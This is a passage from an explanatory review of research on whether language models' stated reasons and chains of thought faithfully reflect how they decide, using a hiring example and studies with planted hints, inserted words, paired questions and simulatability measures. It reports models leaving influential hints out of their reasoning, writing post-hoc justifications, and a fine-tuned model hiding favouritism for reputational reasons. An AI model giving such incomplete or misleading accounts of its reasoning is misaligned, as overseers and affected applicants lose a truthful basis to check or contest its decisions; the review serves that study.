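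This shows that larger models are better at writing edits that work, but the task may not require any self-knowledge. A model that classifies reviews well and can write a positive review will usually succeed. Two of the three prompts asked for an edit that would change what "the classifier" predicted, without mentioning the model's own decision. In the researchers' sample exchange, the edit changes the film's description from dull and predictable to "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising." That reverses the verdict, but a reader can't tell which of the original words mattered. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit stayed to the original text, but not whether a smaller edit would have worked, so they could not detect the overshooting that Mayne and colleagues found.

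In one prompt, the researchers asked the model to list the words that caused its decision and then change only those words. This prompt usually produced smaller edits that better matched the passages people had marked as important. The researchers argue that it also made the edits less faithful, but their results are mixed. Its edits reversed the decision more often than the plain prompt's in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and less often in 9.

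The results for the three largest Qwen models support the concern. On both tasks, their edits looked better by both measures but reversed the decision less often, so someone who judged these explanations by reading them would have preferred the less faithful ones. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on film reviews, the share of changes that fell on passages people had marked rose from 43% to 60%, while the share of edits that reversed the decision fell from 92% to 82%. This may be the same trade-off that Mayne and colleagues found, since smaller edits are less likely to reverse a decision.

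### Supplying what the model said was missing

If a model says it rejected an option because the option lacks something, one can test that reason by adding the missing thing and asking again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with questions about films and people. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its six main models are small, open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to leading systems.

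In one example, Llama-3.1-8B saw short profiles of six films and had to say which of two films had the director who died later. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. When asked what it had ruled out, it named *The Hole in the Wall* "because the profile does not mention the director's death." Rastogi then added a false sentence to that profile saying that the director died in 2010, and the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. When Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence about Chilean football instead, the model kept its original choice. The stated reason did seem to affect the answer here, although *The Hole in the Wall* was not one of the two films in the question.

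Rastogi also added both sentences to an option the model had not mentioned. If the model really looks for a date of death, supplying one should help that option too. The first round of tests used three models and four options, the second used three different models and four options, and the third used the original models and six options. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the first edit moved the choice to the edited option more often than the second did. The corrected *p*-values are in brackets.

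| Comparison | Original models, four options | Other models, four options | Original models, six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, added to the rejected option | 3.57 (0.021) | 1.67 (1.00) | 2.13 (0.149) |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, added to the unmentioned option | 2.83 (0.243) | 3.25 (0.245) | 4.40 (0.017) |
| Missing fact, added to the rejected or the unmentioned option | 1.89 (0.243) | 0.83 (1.00) | 2.04 (0.035) |
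| Irrelevant sentence, added to the rejected or the unmentioned option | 2.11 (0.349) | 1.22 (1.00) | 4.00 (0.0008) |

The main result is an odds ratio of 3.57 (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26). Out of about 380 cases, there were 25 in which only the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected option, and 7 in which only the irrelevant sentence did. The difference is real, but it is small because the two sentences had the same result in all the other cases.

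Some of the twelve comparisons may look significant by chance, and eight were not significant after a correction for this. Those eight include all four comparisons with the second set of models, and the one Rastogi designed the study to detect, the effect of the missing fact on the unmentioned option in the first round. With six options, that effect was still significant after the correction, but it depended on one model, Mistral-7B.

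In Rastogi's strongest result, from the test with six options, the same irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected option than to the unmentioned one. The option a model names as rejected is often its second choice, so almost any change to it might alter the decision. A switch after an edit is therefore weak evidence for the stated reason unless an irrelevant edit has also been tried. Even the main result may partly reflect style, because the irrelevant sentences fitted less naturally into the profiles. In the third of cases where the two sentences were most similar in how naturally they fitted, the odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant.

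In about 32% of the cases where a model complained that a specific fact was missing, the profile contained that fact. A reader can catch these errors by checking the profile, without running an experiment. Asking also produced reasons that the models would not otherwise have given. In a pilot with 40 questions and three models, the models explained what a rejected option lacked in 21% of cases when they weren't asked and 73% when they were. Their accuracy was 68% either way.

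### How prompts and fine-tuning change the reason

A developer or employer can also change the kind of reason a model gives. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) gave three models moral dilemmas set at work and at home. In one type, the model plays an administrator who finds that an unqualified person was selected through favouritism. It must either process the decision silently or leak the evidence to the person who lost out, and give its reason.

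The researchers fine-tuned one version of each model on social norms such as fairness, and another on texts that recommend breaking those norms for personal advantage. Two of the researchers then classified a sample of the explanations, 20 for each combination of model version and prompt.

With no special instructions, the original Llama model appealed to rules or professional duties in 40% of cases and to moral principles in another 40%. After the norm-breaking fine-tuning, 85% of its explanations appealed to self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. But when the fine-tuned model had a system prompt (a standing instruction that the user does not normally see) to be honest and fair, all of its explanations appealed to moral principles. A prompt favouring self-interest had the opposite effect on the original model, making 85% of its explanations self-interested. The fine-tuning had less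 effect on the Qwen model, and about 70% of its explanations still appealed to moral principles afterwards.

In Cheah and colleagues' notation, a system prompt is part of X, and fine-tuning changes both f and g. The decisions often changed along with the reasons. In one example, the original Llama model exposed the favouritism, while the fine-tuned one hid it "to maintain confidentiality and avoid reputational damage." The new reason may therefore accurately explain the new decision, or it may be wording borrowed from the training texts. The models' explanations shared many key terms with those texts, and a single model, GPT-5 mini, had written all the norm-breaking advice.

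Nguyen and colleagues argue that such explanations are useful for holding companies to account, even if they do not reveal how the model decided. People judge officials by the reasons they give in public, and an auditor could judge a model the same way. This makes sense if the auditor wants to know whether a system gives people acceptable reasons. It helps the rejected engineer less, because her employer could add a line about fairness to the system prompt, and she might then receive a letter about fairness whatever had led the model to reject her.

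## Reasoning written before the answer

The recruiter could ask the model to write out its reasoning first and give its verdict last. This text, the chain of thought, has a stronger claim to explain the verdict than anything the model writes afterwards, because the model has it in view when it generates the verdict. If X is again the prompt, Z the text, Y the decision, and U and U′ the hidden influences, the order is now:

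Z = g(X, U′)

Y = f(X, Z, U)

Z is now an input to f, so a sentence about a missing degree may lead the model to answer "reject". But X is also an input, so the model can still respond directly to the résumé, the name at the top and any remark by the recruiter, whatever it has just written. Camburu and colleagues prevented this in their two-network design by showing the second network only the explanation, but ordinary chatbots don't have this restriction.

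Readers therefore have to ask both whether the answer depends on the reasoning and whether the reasoning mentions everything the answer depends on. Cheah and colleagues use the term causal faithfulness when the answer depends on the reasoning, and explanatory faithfulness when the reasoning reflects how the model decided. Reasoning can have one without the other. Suppose the recruiter's prompt includes the remark "she seems weak to me", and the model then writes a paragraph about the applicant's missing degree, which leads it to reject her. The rejection depends on the reasoning, but the reasoning leaves out the remark that led the model to write it.

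### Cutting the reasoning short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered chains of thought to test whether answers depend on them. They gave a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought per question, with an average length of four sentences.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers could cut the reasoning off after any sentence and ask for the answer immediately. If the answer stayed the same, the missing sentences had made no difference to it. They could also insert a mistake and let the model continue from there. When they changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. It had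 followed the wrong number in its reasoning, although the right one was still in the question.

For each task, they plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the original reasoning they had kept. The area above that curve measures how much the answers depended on the reasoning. An area of zero means that the tampering never changed an answer.

| Task | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
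|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic exam questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. The model already got 96% of the easiest science questions right without reasoning, so the reasoning could add little. Reasoning can also affect answers without improving them, and on HellaSwag it made them worse.

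The text might also matter for reasons other than its meaning, such as giving the model extra computation before it answers or carrying information in its phrasing that human readers miss. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots and found no gain in accuracy, so extra computation alone did not explain the benefit. When another model paraphrased the reasoning, accuracy stayed about the same, which counts against the idea that the phrasing carries hidden information.

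Answers depended less on the written reasoning as models became more capable. On seven of the eight tasks, writing out reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, dependence was also lower in larger models and on easier sums. Someone who wants a model's answers to rely on its written reasoning might therefore have to choose a less capable model, at least for simple tasks.

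If the answer stays the same after the tampering, the written reasoning may still be accurate. The model may have carried out the same steps internally before writing them down, in which case deleting the text would not change the answer. Lanham and colleagues accept this, and they had no independent record of the model's internal process to compare with the text. If the answer changes, the model did use the text, but the text may still have left something out.

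### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues tested for omissions in the same year by planting an influence in the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentioned it. In one kind of prompt, the correct answer was in the same position in every worked example. As Lanham and colleagues describe the result, the model's answers followed the planted bias while its reasoning gave a different explanation. This design lets researchers know one cause of the answer without looking inside the model, but they learn about only that cause.

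Later researchers applied the same method to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, usually with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic inserted six kinds of hint into exam questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation is not necessarily more complete. When reinforcement learning made a model use hints more, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

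These rates are low, but they may be far lower for ordinary models. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue in its prompt 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training.

Young repeated the experiment on twelve reasoning models whose parameters are public. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. If the model moved from another option to the hinted one, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Claude Sonnet 4 then read the reasoning and judged whether it relied on the hint. The main measure was:

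acknowledgement rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

The average was 69.7%. Individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and parameter count explained little of the difference. The kind of hint had a large effect.

| Content of the hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
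| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is this option | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone broke into the answer key and found this option | 3,232 | 79.4% |

A recruiter's remark that an applicant seems weak is more like the professor's opinion than a stolen answer key, so it may be the kind of influence that models often leave out of their reasoning.

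Part of the lowest rate may be noise. Young ran each version only once, so a model could have switched to the hinted answer by chance, in which case it would be right not to mention the hint. The sixth hint, which only moved the target answer to the top of the list, gives a rough idea of how often this happens: 186 of about 6,000 answers switched to the target. If chance switches were that common for every hint, they would make up more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the table's first row, but only about 6% of the 3,232 in its last.

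DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test. The other two figures for a model of that name are 39% and 59%, so none of the three is a fixed property of the model. Young suggests that the new test had more explicit hints than Chen and colleagues' test and a more generous judge, and that the model itself may have been updated.

Even on identical texts, the rate depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young also tried a procedure that first searched for telltale phrases, such as a statement that the professor "believes" something, and sent only the remaining texts to a panel of three models. This procedure counted 97.3% of the texts influenced by the professor as acknowledging the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. A chain of thought can mention an opinion without treating it as the reason for the answer, as in "The recruiter finds her weak, but I will look at her skills", which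 implies that the remark played no part.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that these tests wrongly classify incomplete accounts as unfaithful. Any short account leaves out most of what happened in the network, so reasoning that omits a hint may still describe other things that influenced the answer.

Researchers first reproduced the usual result in three small models, where at least 80% of the answers that a hint had changed came with reasoning that did not mention the hint. They then replaced that reasoning with three dots. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did, so the models had been using some of the reasoning that fails the hint test.

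Their most informative experiment separates two routes by which a hint can reach the answer. Let x be the question and x_h the question with the hint. Let c be the reasoning the model wrote without the hint, and c_h the reasoning it wrote with the hint but without mentioning it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over questions:

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

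Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 10% (these numbers are invented). Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises it to 40%, a direct effect of 30 points. Using the new reasoning without the hint raises it from 10% to 35%, an indirect effect of 25 points.

With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was significantly different from zero for all three models on all three tasks, and often about as large as the direct effect. The hint probably changed which arguments the models wrote down, and those arguments then influenced the answer. The model in the hiring example would be doing the same thing if it wrote about a missing degree because the recruiter called the applicant weak.

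The model that judged whether a text mentioned the hint caught only 31% of the real mentions, so some of the texts counted as not mentioning the hint may have mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on texts that contained no hint words, and their conclusions held.

They also sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* would mention the hint. With the professor's hint and a small Gemma model, this chance reached almost 90% at *k* = 16. They take the steady rise as a sign of incompleteness, but it would also appear if the model mentioned the hint at random. If each chain has a probability *q* of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ, which is 89% for *q* = 0.13 and *k* = 16. At that *q*, a recruiter who reads one chain would see no mention of the hint 87% of the time. With the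 data tag, and with black squares that marked an answer, more samples barely raised the chance of a mention for the small models.

Zaman and Srivastava claim only that omitting a hint does not prove a chain of thought unfaithful, and they are right. Whether the omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A developer can still learn something about which arguments the model used from an incomplete chain of thought, but it won't help an applicant who suspects that her name counted against her if it leaves out the effect of her name.

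### Contradictions without a planted hint

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning is more reliable without artificial hints planted to mislead the model. It used 4,834 pairs of plain questions, such as whether one place lies south of another and the same question with the places swapped. In every pair, the right answer is yes to one question and no to the other.

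Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When the places were swapped, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200. In one of these wrong answers, it reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents, an objection it did not raise to the original question. In other cases, models gave the same film different release dates depending on the order of the question.

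Each text looks reasonable alone, and the problem appears only when the two are compared, as with the résumé under the names Williams and Baker. The researchers think the models are often biased towards yes or no on a given type of question and then write reasoning to fit. They flagged a pair only if accuracy on its two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched such a bias. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of flagged pairs, at 13.49%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it could reason at length before answering.

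The researchers acknowledge that a different word order might lead the model to recall different facts, so the reasoning could be faithful but based on wrong information. They think this is less likely because the lean is systematic and a model sometimes keeps the same facts for one version of a question but changes them for the other. They could also partly detect the lean in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began.

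The low rates for reasoning models suggest that contradictions are rare, but they don't establish that the reasoning is complete. A screening model that always marks down graduates of a certain college without saying so would pass this test, because it would never contradict itself. Tests that rely on visible failures also have less to measure as models improve, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead tested whether explanations help an observer predict a model's other outputs. They found that explanations, including chains of thought, do help.

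### Do hard tasks force the steps into the text?

Defenders of chain of thought reply that most of these failures come from tasks in which the model hardly needs to reason, such as when it can copy a professor's answer. Hard problems should be different, because a standard language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. If a problem takes more consecutive steps than fit into that computation, the model can reach the answer only by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, as a person does with long multiplication.

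Lanham and colleagues' results on addition problems fit this argument, since models relied more on their written reasoning when the sums were harder. In 2026, Arav Dhoot found that eleven models seldom followed a hint that required calculation unless they wrote the calculation out, although the kinds of calculation they needed to write out varied by model.

But the argument applies only to steps that the model cannot do without writing them out. A name, an accent on a letter or a recruiter's remark can shift a verdict without any calculation, so the model need not mention it. Screening a résumé for three years of experience takes little calculation, even when the stakes for the applicant are high. The reasoning might have to show how the model added up her months of employment, but it could still omit the detail that counted against her.

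Even on hard mathematics problems, a model's written reasoning may not fully account for its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models sometimes reached a correct conclusion through a step that did not follow, then presented the conclusion as proved. When the researchers showed the same model that step in a separate conversation, it classified the step as illogical.

The boundary also moves as models improve, because a more capable model can do more without writing anything down. Most of the models Dhoot tested had to write out the steps to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not need to.

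### What the user actually sees

Researchers usually study the full chain of thought, but a recruiter may see only the final answer and a few sentences of justification. Young searched both texts for words related to the hint, such as "professor", and found them in an average of about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%.

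Young reads the gap as a sign that models suppress what they have acknowledged in their reasoning. But a final answer is much shorter than the reasoning and might drop the hint along with most other details. A keyword search also counts reasoning that merely repeats the prompt. Either way, the justification the recruiter sees may omit an influence that the full reasoning states.

Many products do not show the full reasoning. Recent Claude models, including Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, provide a summary, as do OpenAI's closed GPT models and Google's Gemini models. DeepSeek-R1 and many other open-weight models provide the original text.

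A summary can omit parts of the model's reasoning, so if the recruiter's remark is missing from it, the recruiter cannot tell whether the model left the remark out of its reasoning or the summary dropped it. People outside the company also cannot run Lanham and colleagues' tests on a product that shows only a summary, because the tests involve cutting short or corrupting the original text. An employer who wants to check a screening model's reasoning later would need a model that provides the full text, and would have to store that text with each decision.

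## Testing whether a stated reason was the real one

The rejected engineer now has a stated reason, "too little experience", and perhaps a page of reasoning that leads up to it. There is no record of the real reason to check this against. The company could save every number the network computed while it processed her résumé, but none of those billions of numbers would be labelled "reason for rejection".

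Researchers therefore check explanations against something they can observe, usually whether the output changes when they change the input. The planted-hint studies added a hint. Other researchers change a word, a fact or several facts at once, often to fix a flaw in an earlier test.

### Inserting a word

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted words into a question until the model changed its answer. They counted the model's new explanation as unfaithful if it did not mention the inserted words.

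In one example, the model read a description of a musician in a black suit, followed by the sentence "A tall person in a suit." It answered that the description neither implies nor contradicts the sentence, because not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model switched its answer to "contradiction". The new answer was correct because the suit is black, but the model's explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention the color.

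The researchers trained several versions of T5-base, a small language model, to answer questions and explain the answers. For each question they tried up to 32 insertions, half of them random adjectives and adverbs and half proposed by a second network. The worst result was on everyday multiple-choice questions, where they changed the model's answer to 67% of the questions. In 88% of those cases they found an explanation that left out the inserted word, so the failure rate across all the questions was 59%.

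The 59% figure is not the share of the model's explanations that were unfaithful. The researchers were searching for failures, and they note that trying more insertions could reveal more. Passing the test is also only weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because it can mention the inserted word but omit everything else that mattered.

The score also depends on which cases are counted. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapts the test to models that process images as well as text. In its main version, an example fails only if the insertion changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it. If 2 insertions in 100 change the answer and the model mentions neither, it scores 98%. The researchers therefore also report how often the model mentions the insertion when the answer changes, which in this example would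 be 0%.

Atanasova and colleagues also gave models only the reasons they had stated for an answer. If those reasons were enough to produce the answer, the model should give the same answer again. One model was given a sentence saying that people were talking outside a building and had to judge whether they were having a chat before going in to work. It answered that this was uncertain, because "people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". When the researchers gave it just "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered that the first sentence implies the second.

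On a task where the model picks which of two sentences defies common sense, up to 40% of explanations failed this version of the test. But the researchers had to write separate rules for each task to turn explanations into new questions, and they found none that worked for the multiple-choice questions.

### What a changed answer shows

An inserted word can change a model's answer without being a reason for it. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledged that the new word may instead make the model focus on another part of the question. They suspected that this was rare but did not check.

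*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that is hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, read about an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and had to say whether the man was outdoors. It gave "cannot tell" a probability of 99.8%, explaining that he might be sweeping inside a building. When the researchers described the building as "greyish", the model gave "yes" a probability of 93.8%, explaining that sweeping the ground implies that he is outdoors.

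The second explanation is unfaithful in the sense that no reader would guess from it what had changed the answer. But a building's colour is no evidence that a man is outdoors, and it is hard to believe that the model was using a rule about grey buildings that its explanation left out. The example may simply show that the model's answers are erratic.

Herrewijnen and colleagues make this objection to faithfulness tests in general. A language model may change its answer when someone removes a comma, so researchers cannot assume it will respond similarly to similar inputs. They should measure this sensitivity separately before they treat a changed answer as evidence about the model's reasons. For example, they could also insert words that should make no difference, as Rastogi did with the sentence about Chilean football.

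Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that chance can change an answer, and that odd inputs can produce odd behaviour, such as a refusal to answer. Siegel and colleagues set the temperature to zero to limit random variation. They also had a model rate how natural the altered sentences were and kept the top 5%, after finding that the top 20% still included many highly unnatural ones. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), a GPT model wrote 20 coherent insertions for each input. This makes the sentences more natural, but Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that text written by a language model may contain patterns that people miss but other models respond to.

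### Counting mentions of words that changed nothing

A model can easily get a perfect score on the insertion test by repeating the whole question as its explanation, since that mentions every inserted word. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) argue that a good explanation must also leave out words that made no difference, so a test should count those words too.

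Suppose researchers insert a word into each of 100 questions, with these results:

| | Word mentioned | Word not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Answer stayed the same | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The insertion test uses only the top row and gives a score of 15/20, or 75%. The Phi-CCT, which Siegel and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses the whole table. It is the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it:

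φ = (15 × 60 − 5 × 20) / √(20 × 80 × 35 × 65) = 800 / 1,908 ≈ 0.42

A score of 1 would mean that the model mentioned exactly the words that changed its answer, and a score of 0 would mean that whether it mentioned a word was unrelated to that word's influence on the answer.

Now suppose the model mentions 90% of inserted words whether or not they matter. It mentions 18 of the 20 influential words and 72 of the other 80. It scores 90% on the insertion test, but its Phi-CCT is zero because the numerator is now 18 × 8 − 2 × 72 = 0. If it mentions every word, the formula gives 0/0, because a correlation is undefined unless both quantities vary. Cheah and colleagues, who adapt the Phi-CCT to train models, count this case as zero.

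The original version from 2024, called the CCT, also takes account of how far each word shifted the model's probabilities. A word that moves an answer from 49% to 51% can change the model's choice, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% may not, even though its effect is much larger. The researchers measure the shift by adding up the changes in the probabilities of all the possible answers and dividing by two:

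shift = ½ × Σ |P(answer before) − P(answer after)|

For the greyish building, "yes" rose from 0.2% to 93.8% and "cannot tell" fell from 99.8% to 6.1%, so the shift was 0.94 out of a possible 1. The CCT is the correlation, across examples, between the size of this shift and whether the explanation mentions the word.

This correction can change which explanations appear more faithful. In the 2024 experiments, a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters failed to mention 24% of influential words on multiple-choice questions and 29% on pairs of sentences from e-SNLI, so the multiple-choice explanations did better on the insertion test. But their CCT was only 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the sentence pairs. The multiple-choice explanations tended to repeat much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words, influential or not.

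Many companies do not reveal their models' probabilities, so Siegel and colleagues developed the Phi-CCT, a simpler version of the CCT that does not need them. Across their 2025 experiments, Phi-CCT scores accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT scores, compared with 9% for insertion test scores.

Both correlations have their own flaw because they depend on how often the insertions change the answer. In the table, the model mentions 75% of influential words and 25% of the others. If it kept the same rates but only 1.4% of insertions changed its answer, as happened with Qwen2.5-72B on one task, its Phi-CCT would fall from 0.42 to about 0.13, because most of the words it mentioned would have made no difference. Models that write short explanations therefore tend to score better, even if they miss more of the words that mattered.

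To avoid this, Siegel and colleagues ask a model for explanations of several lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive. For each length, they plot the share of influential words the explanations mention against the share of uninfluential words they mention, then measure the area under the curve. This score, the F-AUROC, is 0.5 for a model whose mentions are unrelated to influence and 1 for a perfect model. The single pair of rates in the table gives a score of (1 + 0.75 − 0.25)/2 = 0.75, however rarely the answer changes.

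All these scores depend on matching words, so a senseless explanation can pass. If the model in the first example had written "A blue man is not a tall person", it would have got full credit for mentioning "blue". Siegel and colleagues also used common-sense questions, where a capable model's real reason is probably also respectable. In hiring, the interesting cases are those where an employer would not want to give the real reason.

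### Consistent or faithful?

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that these tests can show at most whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether its explanations are faithful, because they examine only what the model writes in response to various inputs. A model could produce its answers and its explanations by different processes, and the two could still agree. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore consider consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

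Parcalabescu and Frank ran the existing tests, including the insertion test and the tampering tests of Lanham and colleagues, on 11 open models and five tasks. The tests gave different results for the same models and data, which is a good reason not to treat any one score as a model's level of faithfulness. Some of the tests may still detect an aspect of faithfulness, because a model might mention the inserted words that influenced its answer and yet give the same answer when mistakes are added to its chain of thought.

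Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input token contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. A token's contribution is its Shapley value, which is the average change in the probability of an output from adding that token to different selections of the other tokens. If "one year" contributed most to the rejection and "no degree" contributed most to the explanation, the score would be low.

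CC-SHAP does not require anyone to write altered questions, but its calculation hides parts of the input, so the model still has to process unnatural text. Parcalabescu and Frank call it a small step towards testing faithfulness but classify it as a measure of self-consistency.

Passing a consistency test does not reveal how a network reached its answer. Failing one can be more informative than the word "consistency" suggests, because researchers compare the explanation with an effect that they produced themselves. If changing the name on a résumé reliably turns an acceptance into a rejection, and the explanation never mentions the name, then the explanation has left out a cause, whatever happened inside the network. That may be all the applicant needs to know, but a researcher who wants to understand the network would need to know more.

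Another way to check a test is to try it on explanations that are certain to be bad. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) used a network that normally receives two sentences and a label before it writes an explanation. The researchers withheld all but one of these inputs and examined whether metrics gave the resulting explanations lower scores. A metric must detect such crude failures to be useful, but passing this check doesn't show that it would detect a subtle omission.

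### Changing a whole concept

Single words are a poor way to test whether a hiring model responded to an applicant's sex, because it may show in her name, her pronouns and her membership of a women's engineering society. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests concepts instead. As Mayne and colleagues describe the method, a language model identifies the important concepts in a question, and the researchers then change them and observe the effect on the answer. They can then compare each concept's influence with the importance the explanation gives it.

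A tester could change every sign of the engineer's sex in her résumé and run both versions through the model many times. If the rejection rate fell from 70% to 50%, her sex would have a causal effect of 20 percentage points in this test. An explanation that discussed only her experience would have left out something important.

Mayne and colleagues object that changing one concept at a time misses the effects of combinations. If the applicant lacks both the experience and a compulsory licence, the model still rejects her when researchers supply only one. They would conclude that neither matters, and would judge a correct explanation that named both to be wrong.

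Changing one fact can also make it contradict the rest of the case, as when a résumé lists ten years of experience but a graduation date last summer. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method to breast cancer records, some of the altered records were medically inconsistent.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Another test measures simulatability, which is whether reading an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. An explanation that reveals how the model decides should improve those predictions. The observer can be a person, but researchers often use another language model because it is cheaper.

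Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied this idea to language models and had a model write the related questions. But a related question may require knowledge that the explanation does not provide. In an example Mayne and colleagues take from this work, a model states that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. The observer must then predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even if the explanation is perfectly faithful, the observer cannot use it to make this prediction without knowing what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

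Chen and colleagues also measured the observer's accuracy only with the explanation. An observer who already expects a hiring model to reject people without experience might predict its decisions well without reading the explanation. Measuring what the explanation adds requires comparing predictions made with and without it.

Mayne and colleagues' *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) addresses both problems. The researchers ask a model about one case, such as a patient who may have heart disease, and collect its answer and explanation. They then choose a similar patient from the same dataset. An observer sees both patients and the model's answer for the first, then predicts its answer for the second, once without the explanation and once with it.

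They call the resulting measure normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, the NSG is 0.10/0.30, or 0.33, which means they removed a third of the observer's errors. An NSG of 1 means the observer makes no errors after reading the explanations, 0 means they do not help, and a negative value means they make the predictions worse. When accuracy is already high, a small improvement can produce a high NSG. For example, raising accuracy from 0.95 to 0.97 gives 0.40.

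### How much explanations help

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with five smaller or cheaper models as observers. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets covering three medical conditions, income, bank marketing, employees who might leave their jobs, and moral dilemmas about a self-driving car. Except in the moral dilemmas, which needed separate treatment, the cases in each pair differed in at most two features.

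The explanations helped observers predict the behavior of every model tested. NSG ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters. For GPT-5.2, the observers' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 35%.

The Qwen 3 models' explanations helped observers more than their chains of thought did, even though the explanations averaged 135 words and the chains of thought 722. The researchers suggest this is because the model is told to state the important features in an explanation, whereas observers have to find them in a long chain of thought.

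NSG also varied by subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, some models' explanations made predictions worse, and Gemma 3 12B's NSG was −30.4%.

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures." The researchers then swapped the men and women. Following the principle would have meant driving straight on again, but GPT-5.2 swerved and killed the men. The principle could justify the first choice, but it does not explain why the model spared the women both times. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

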